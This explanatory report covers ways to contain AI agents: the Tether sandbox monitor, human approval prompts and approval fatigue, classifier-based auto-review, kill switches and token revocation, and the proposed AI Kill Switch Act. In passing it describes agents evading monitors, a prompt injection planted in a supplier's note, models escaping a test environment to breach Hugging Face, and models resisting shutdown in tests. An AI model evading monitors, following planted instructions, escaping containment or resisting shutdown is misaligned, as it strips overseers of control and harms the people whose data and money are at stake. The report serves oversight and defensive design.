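ActPlane checks a program as it runs on the real system. *Tether*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, instead runs each command in a temporary layer over the computer's files. The command can read existing files but writes its changes to the layer. A local program holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it.

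Tether then compares the observed effects with the rules. If the effects comply, it copies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them. A network request must be allowed or blocked before it is sent, because it cannot be taken back.

Suppose an agent may upload status reports but must keep a company's inventory private. It uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory into the same file and then runs the upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical, because copying the inventory into the report also gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The report would still get the label if the agent first copied the inventory through a chain of temporary files.

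System calls do not show exactly which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing information from the first. This catches every transfer that Tether can observe, but it also blocks some harmless actions. For example, a search through every file on the computer counts as reading the secret ones, even if the agent needed none of them.

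The researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks. Some runs included a hidden harmful task, such as stealing data. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, reviews commands. They tested Auto Mode with its normal settings and again with Tether's rules written into its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Ordinary runs interrupted, of 1,590 |
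|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, normal settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

In the third row, a model rather than software applies the rule. Auto Mode had Tether's list of approved addresses but did not consistently block requests to others. It also missed attacks inside scripts, where the command did not show their effects. With those rules, though, it interrupted fewer ordinary runs than Tether did.

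Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action, which excluded database work and programs that continue in the background. The researchers also developed the rules by testing drafts on runs from these collections and revising the ones that did badly. The score is therefore good evidence that rules of this kind can separate harmful from ordinary runs, but weaker evidence that they would do so on unfamiliar work. Of the 74 false blocks, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not mentioned.

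In 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other, recognising the harm would require judging content. For example, an agent might insert a malicious change into a program it is supposed to edit. The system calls look the same as for a useful change, so no rule about the movement of data can distinguish the two. Tether could intercept many of the other excluded runs by forbidding all database connections and background programs, but agents that need either could not do their work.

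The researchers used Lean to prove certain properties of their rules, such as that data marked "secret" never leaves the local network. The proofs cover Tether's simplified description of each action but not the software that derives it from system calls, which the researchers tested instead. In one test, an agent tried to get past the monitor on ten tasks, and its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the faults it exposed. Ten tasks are too few to show that no faults remain, but each repair permanently closed a specific gap.

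Tether would have helped PocketOS only if somebody had left Railway off the list of approved addresses. It cannot yet read encrypted web traffic outside its test environment, so it could not have distinguished a request to delete a volume from a request to change a domain. Railway would have had to separate the two in its own permissions.

### Harm within the permitted access

To be useful, an agent has to be able to change something, which means it can also make the wrong change. The payments assistant must be able to pay suppliers, so it can pay 900 to the wrong one. Anthropic accepts the same limit for Cowork, whose virtual machine cannot stop a compromised agent from damaging files in a folder the user has shared for editing.

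Narrowing an agent's access reduces the harm it can do, but narrowing it too far prevents the agent from doing its work. Code run on claude.ai can do little damage because it cannot reach the user's files, but this also means it cannot reorganise them. A company can often find a better compromise by separating the part of a task that is hard to undo from the rest. An assistant that drafts transfers for someone else to release does not need permission to make payments, and an agent that analyses sales can work with a copy of the database.

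Some agents need destructive permissions to do their jobs. An agent used to clear out unused storage must be able to delete storage, and its token cannot be limited to unused volumes unless somebody has recorded which volumes are in use. The company can mark live volumes so that the hosting service blocks their deletion. In case a mark is missing, the company can also delay every deletion and keep backups under a credential that the agent does not have. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the deletion takes effect.

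## Human approval before an action

When an agent needs a dangerous permission for its job, a company can have a person decide on each use. In human approval, the harness, or the system that carries out the action, holds the action until a person accepts it. If the payments assistant proposes a transfer of 900 to a new supplier, the money stays in the account until someone in finance releases it.

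Unlike approval, review happens after the action has taken effect, so a reviewer who finds a mistake can only try to undo it. Supervision means watching the agent and interrupting when something looks wrong. If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the agent continues, whereas an action that needs approval waits until someone gives it. Developers seem to move from approval towards supervision as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

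People who review an agent's work carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command that deletes data or opens a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code, so reading the code later does not make up for a careless approval.

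### What a good decision requires

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. The hold itself does not depend on what the model writes, but whether the person then decides well depends on four conditions:

- The request reaches somebody with authority over whatever the action affects.
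- It shows what the action will actually do.
- The person has time to judge it.
- Requests are rare enough that the person reads each one.

A coding agent that asks before every command often fails all four. It asks whoever is at the keyboard, who may not own what the command changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The user's approval of that cancellation would not count as the colleague's consent.

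Approval prompts also tend to show a command instead of its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. Some cases involved both problems.

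People take longer to answer approval prompts that explain an action's consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median decision time of 33 seconds for these prompts and 16 seconds for bare ones. A developer who receives 300 prompts a day would spend two hours and 45 minutes on explanatory prompts, compared with 80 minutes on bare ones. Explanatory prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks for approval much less often.

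### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If only one in 100 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

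In a more direct test of human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

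The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. But fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers accepted the dangerous command even early in a session. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make an automated alternative the default.

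Outside experiments, many people find ways to stop approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

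Software that learns from past approvals can make this worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want prompts to show whether an action is reversible and to let users reject a whole approach, because a user who refuses one command may soon face another that does the same thing.

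### Clearer prompts and fewer prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The approval prompt is for sending report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the records the user wanted to keep private.

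Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
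| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and less expected.

Yan (2026) found in an experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that asking people for approval less often did not make them more careful. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

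One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight necessary actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, of which they blocked 54%. A third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40%. They mostly chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so the figures overstate the harm. But participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

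People also approve bad actions because they trust automated advice too much. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Hossain and colleagues cite another, in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also increased their false confidence. An approver faces a similar risk when the agent gives reasons for its request. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the text its automated reviewer reads, because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The developer using the agent usually still sees them.

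### Letting a classifier answer the prompts

Because people accept nearly every request, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model make most approval decisions. Tether's developers used one such feature, Claude Code's auto mode, for comparison. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in it.

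Claude Code's auto mode allows file reading and edits within the project without a classifier check. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reviews what was flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person to decide, or shuts the agent down if nobody is available.

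OpenAI's Auto-review applies only when Codex tries to run something outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that, of a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so the user received three questions instead of 720.

Independent researchers found much higher error rates when they tested these reviewers on deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code in the spring (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Yang, Zhou and colleagues later tested three products on the same tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

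| Product | Tested by | Cases | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Real actions by its staff's agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic oversteps and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 93% | 10% |
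| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 80% | 31% |

The developers' figures and the independent ones measure different things. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The ambiguous requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which makes mistakes far more likely than in ordinary work. In Ji and colleagues' test, 37% of the actions that changed something were file edits that auto mode does not send to the classifier.

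Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers often lacked the rule they needed. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the products missed 8% to 26% of those recorded actions and wrongly blocked at most 3% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Switching to a stronger reviewer model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

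In unclear cases there is good reason to ask a person, because the user knows whose files they meant and a classifier cannot infer that if nobody has written it down.

A classifier that replaces approval prompts is a guardrail model, so it isn't a control that works regardless of instruction. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

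A classifier can still be much better than a hurried person at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them in the study of 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

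### Where approval works best

None of these experiments tested a finance manager who releases two or three large payments a day. Suppose the payments assistant makes 200 transfers a day and needs approval only for the three that go to new recipients. The manager can spend ten minutes on each and phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice. The manager has authority over the money and can easily see what each transfer will do from the amount and the account.

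The bank should enforce the hold so that no payment can bypass it. The bank can also show the recipient and amount from its own records, so the manager does not have to rely on the assistant's description. The approval must apply only to that exact payment and lapse if any detail changes. The manager needs a login that the assistant cannot use, or the assistant could approve its own transfers. If nobody answers, the payment must stay on hold.

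This kind of approval would have suited the PocketOS deletion, because deleting a live storage volume is rare and hard to reverse, and Railway knew which volume the request concerned. If Railway had held the request until somebody confirmed it on a page naming the production volume, that person could have noticed that the agent was not working in staging.

Such a hold lets the bank guarantee that a person has approved each payment to a new recipient, but not that the person decided correctly. Even where a law requires human oversight, a manager who approves every request adds little protection, and a careful one can still believe a well-made fake invoice. The company can limit the loss from a mistaken approval by having the bank refuse any payment above a fixed amount, even one the manager has approved.

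## Stopping an agent that is already running

If a bad action gets past every check, the company has to stop the agent before it does more. A kill switch is meant to do this, but stopping an agent can mean five different acts, and a product or law that covers one may not cover the others.

### Five meanings of "stop"

| Act | Who can do it | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model's output | The provider or the deployer | Seconds |
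| Cancel tool calls in progress | Whoever runs the tool | Seconds, if the tool allows it |
| Withdraw credentials | The deployer, or the service that accepts them | Immediately to over an hour |
| End other agents it started | Whoever runs each one | Seconds, once somebody has found them |
| Undo effects | Usually a third party, such as a bank | Minutes to days, or never |

A model writes nothing until the harness sends it a prompt, so the deployer can halt an agent by shutting down the harness. The model may still be partway through a response, though. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, closing the connection ends an ordinary response, but a background response continues if the connection drops. The deployer has to end it with a separate command, described in OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. The provider can also halt the model by refusing the deployer's requests, which requires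 no access to the deployer's computers.

Stop buttons in agent products can take effect late or fail. According to Databricks' *Agent mode*, a cancelled response stops at the next "agent boundary", which probably means a step already under way can finish. In tRPC-Agent-Go, a framework for building agents, a cancel request must by default reach the copy of the server that started the run. Any other copy usually replies that it cannot find the run, and the agent continues.

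Stopping the output does not cancel a tool call that the harness has already sent. Cancelling such a call is an optional feature of the Model Context Protocol. In the protocol's Ruby library, the tool's own code has to check for a cancellation notice and exit early. A tool that never checks will run to the end, and the harness may not receive the result. If the call was a payment, the company would then have to ask the bank whether it went through.

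Withdrawing credentials can stop an agent that nobody can find, because the service rejects its requests wherever they come from. But many services accept an access token, a temporary pass, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, and Microsoft reconsiders access when the software requests a new one. If a company disables an assistant that makes one transfer a minute and has 55 minutes left on its token, the assistant could make 55 more transfers.

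An agent may also have started other agents, which can continue running without it. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* documents a command that sends another agent a request to cancel a task. The request works only if that agent acts on it before the task finishes. To stop every agent, the company needs a record of which ones the first agent started and where they run.

Effects are the hardest to reverse, because somebody else usually controls the record. Railway could restore PocketOS's database because it kept separate backups. A bank can cancel a transfer it has not yet sent, but nobody can reliably recall an email once a stranger has read it.

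### A pending transfer and a copied credential

Suppose the payments assistant gets an access token at 10:00, valid for an hour. It starts a second agent to match invoices to orders, and the second agent copies the token from a shared file. At 10:20 the assistant asks the bank to send 900 to the wrong supplier. The bank accepts the request and schedules the payment for 10:30. An employee notices the mistake at 10:22.

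| Time | What the company does | Assistant | Second agent | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:22 | The employee types "stop" | May continue | Can pay | Pending |
| 10:23 | An engineer shuts down the assistant's harness | Stopped | Can pay | Pending |
| 10:24 | An administrator disables the assistant's identity | Stopped | Can pay until 11:00 | Pending |
| 10:26 | The bank blocks the token | Stopped | Cannot pay | Pending |
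| 10:28 | The finance manager cancels the transfer | Stopped | Cannot pay | Cancelled |

The typed message may have no effect. Shutting down the harness stops the assistant, but the tool call has already finished and can't be cancelled. Disabling the identity prevents the assistant from getting new tokens, but the copied token remains valid for another 36 minutes. In that time, the second agent could still pay other suppliers up to the daily cap.

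The bank can block both agents at once because they use the same token. But the second agent can still send email with a different credential, so someone has to find and shut down its harness. The finance manager also needs a separate login to cancel the transfer, because the assistant's login no longer works.

The company would have done better to call the bank first. A freeze on outgoing payments at 10:23 would have held the transfer and shut out both agents in one step, although it would also have delayed everyone else's payments. After 10:30, the bank could only have tried to get the money back from the supplier.

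### What commercial kill switches leave running

Okta, which manages logins for other organisations, announced on 30 April that its product for controlling AI agents was generally available (Okta, 2026). On its product page, Okta promises "an instant kill switch" and containment across every system, but its support article describes a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing tokens still work until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger the switch automatically, so a company that wants a fast response has to set up its own alerts and have somebody ready to act on them.

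A gateway can close part of this gap. According to Okta's list of agent statuses, if an agent's requests pass through Okta's Agent Gateway, deactivating the agent also blocks its unexpired tokens. That would not help if the second agent in the example sent the copied token directly to the bank, bypassing the gateway. Deactivation also leaves the agent's credentials in place. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the provider's application.

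Universal Logout, a separate Okta feature, applies to users, so it matters for agents that use an employee's login. Okta asks each supported app to end that employee's sessions, including any the agent is using. Okta's *Build Universal Logout for your app* tells developers to cancel session cookies and refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens. It does not require them to cancel access tokens, because that may be technically impossible. A "success" reply means only that the app is attempting the logout. Universal Logout also clears access tokens that Okta issued to apps, but each app manages the tokens it issues itself, according to Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*.

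Microsoft's equivalent is part of Entra, its identity service. *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent without affecting others, or set a policy that prevents all agent identities from getting new tokens. Some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's tools are registered as ordinary applications, so a policy for agent identities would not cover them. Microsoft recommends first running the policy in a mode that only reports what it would block. A company has to do this before an emergency to know which of its work would fail.

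Refusing to issue new tokens leaves existing ones valid. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that Microsoft's continuous access evaluation addresses this by reassessing access when a critical event occurs, such as the deletion of an account. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that, for supported applications, the feature can cut off a disabled identity within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90. But it covers only Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own services, and only applications that belong to a single organisation and request the feature, so it would not affect the token at the bank.

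### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

These products let the deployer decide whether to stop an agent. A bill in the US Congress would instead require providers to have an off switch and let the government order its use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

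- Stop inference, meaning the process by which the model produces output.
- Terminate users' access to the system.
- Suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk.
- Shut down the system.

All four concern the AI system or people's access to it. None includes cancelling a pending transfer, withdrawing a credential that the deployer issued or undoing the effects of an action. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference, and it sets no maximum time for either. The sponsors' summary also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, as a required ability, but the bill only requires the department to consider mandating it, as one of several graduated measures.

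A system is covered if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Read strictly, the revenue test could exempt a company whose first large model came out this year, because that model earned nothing last year. The department could correct this, since it would update both definitions by rule every year.

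The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
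- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second form requires harm. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation. A coding agent that edits its own permissions file to finish a task might therefore qualify, even if it causes no harm. The company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

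Once the department determines that an incident has occurred, it can order any of the four actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order remains in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

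Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that defied an order for 25 days could owe $500 million, equal to the annual revenue at which the bill starts to apply to a company. But a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As written, this could excuse a company whose switch broke during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch in that time.

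### Whether the incidents behind the bill would count

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents. The better known is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that had left an isolated test environment. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July. The disclosure therefore cannot have shaped that text, which may be why the bill fits the incident poorly.

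The main difficulty is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in an internal test of hacking ability. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the models reached another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the models were still carrying out structured testing, which the bill does not define.

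Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second doubt, because the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others, while OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the breach mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. This doubt seems less serious than the first, because a company must offer a system to others to be covered, but the bill defines a covered system only by its computing cost. OpenAI could be covered because it sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, and the prototype could be covered if it cost enough to develop. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale.

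Even with clear legal authority, the department would have struggled to act in time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. When Hugging Face first announced that an AI agent was responsible, it did not know which model powered the agent, and the department cannot send an order until it knows which company should receive it. OpenAI could stop its own models without an order, but it first had to notice what they were doing.

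In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson of the breach is not that an AI "went rogue", and that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. The gap between the breach and the bill supports the second claim.

The other incident fits even less well. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Under the bill, Homeland Security could issue an order only after a covered incident, and a weakness that researchers discover probably isn't one.

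### Deployers and downloaded models

A company that uses an assistant only for its own payments would have no duties under the bill, because it does not offer the system to anyone else, but an order would still affect it. The provider would have to notify operators and users as soon as practicable after receiving the order, so a deployer might learn of the shutdown when its agents stop working. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity, and Anthropic's customers had a similar experience in June. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move work to a backup system or an earlier model.

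A shutdown at the provider might also fail to stop the deployer's agent. Some harnesses switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. The assistant would then continue with the same tools and credentials, and its new model would read the same hostile email. A deployer that wants an emergency stop therefore has to make sure its backup arrangements don't undo it.

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The bill applies to systems offered through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", but it is unclear whether a download counts. A company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights could shut down its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. If the rules required it to stop those copies too, it could comply only by not publishing the weights. The department would probably settle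 this question in the rules, because it would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions.

A deployer that runs a downloaded model avoids the risk that a provider will suddenly withdraw it. However, no provider can help to stop the agent, so the deployer depends entirely on its own controls and on services such as the bank.

### The case for the bill and the objections

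As of late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists twelve cosponsors, including two Republicans, and no votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in early January. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it.

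The sponsors argue that no law requires the companies with the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. That ability matters more as AI systems begin to make payments and control equipment. Supporters add that models have sometimes resisted shutdown in controlled tests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, also sees a commercial benefit, since customers may trust an agent with more important work if its developer can reliably stop it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement.

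Much of the criticism concerns who decides. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the law and national security publication *Lawfare*, that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does name the department that gives the order and the officials it must consult. It is much weaker on what would be shut off and when, because it does not define "shut down" and an incident need not involve any harm.

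Even if the law stayed as it is, the government could still shut off AI systems. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarises another *Lawfare* article, in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June order exposed enormous federal power over advanced AI with no coherent rules for using it. The bill would add a procedure and a right of appeal for orders under its own provisions. But it does not limit the use of export controls, so a future administration could still choose that older, less orderly route.

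Choosing the right thing to shut off takes information that officials may not have. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out that a stop can act at many levels, from one user's network address to a whole data centre. Broader stops cause more disruption. Officials first have to find out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop, and how to confirm that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough when somebody misuses a commercial model, but several organisations may have to act together to stop an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

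Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI system quickly, even as a last resort. The authorities would first have to locate the computers. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid. If a company would not act voluntarily, the authorities would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it.

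For the incidents seen so far, a local stop may be enough. In an interview with Hall for *Scientific American* (*What even is an AI kill switch?*), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local switch "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use a switch, because they would lose business and help their competitors by shutting down. The bill's penalties would change those incentives once the government had issued an order. Before then, the company would have to decide for itself, probably with incomplete information.

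A switch can also cause harm. The strongest version of this claim is the headline of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The claim is hard to believe about a switch that suspends one account, but more plausible about one that could disable a model on which hospitals and power companies depend. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could run only while they receive a regular signal from the authorities, perhaps once a minute. A rogue AI could not then keep running by blocking an order to stop, but a network fault or an attacker who blocked the signal would also shut down everything else on those chips.

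## From a policy document to a rule a machine can enforce

The AI Kill Switch Act does not define "shut down", and most documents that govern AI agents contain equally open terms. This is normal for a policy document, which states what people intend and who is responsible. An enforceable rule specifies the actions, data and conditions that a program can check. For example, the policy "Payments to suppliers must be reasonable" could become the rule "Block a transfer that would bring the supplier's total for the day above 1,000". Software can't derive the rule from the policy, because somebody first has to choose the amount, the period and what counts as one supplier.

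In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) surveys what people who build AI systems mean by "policy". They use the word for data protection law, the conditions for changing a flight for free, and the tone of a chatbot, among other things. Baracaldo excludes laws such as the EU AI Act from the policies that a machine can enforce today, because people first have to break them down into smaller requirements.

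A law or standard can require a technical capability (such as a way to halt a system), a process (such as a risk assessment) or a record (such as a log). Only a technical capability can stop an agent's action as it happens, although a good process may lead a company to build one.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others perform tasks listed in Annex III. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An assistant that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

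The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the provider's duties. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system, which may not be the one that runs the model. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in oversight measures or by telling the deployer which ones to put in place. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

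Overriding and stopping are technical capabilities, but the article requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no time limit for the stop. Suppose a recruitment agent has queued 300 rejection emails, and the mail service has sent 120 when somebody presses the stop button. The article does not specify whether the stop must also cancel the other 180, withdraw the agent's credentials or end other agents it has started. A button that only halts the model's output might satisfy the wording even if the mail service goes on to send the remaining emails.

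The rule on remote biometric identification is much closer to something a machine could enforce. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A program can require confirmations from two different authorised accounts, though it can't check whether either person looked carefully. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

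The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties, most of which are processes. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

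A program can check whether the logs go back six months, but not whether an overseer is competent. According to IAPP, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who is responsible for the recruitment agent, but not whether that person has a login that can stop it.

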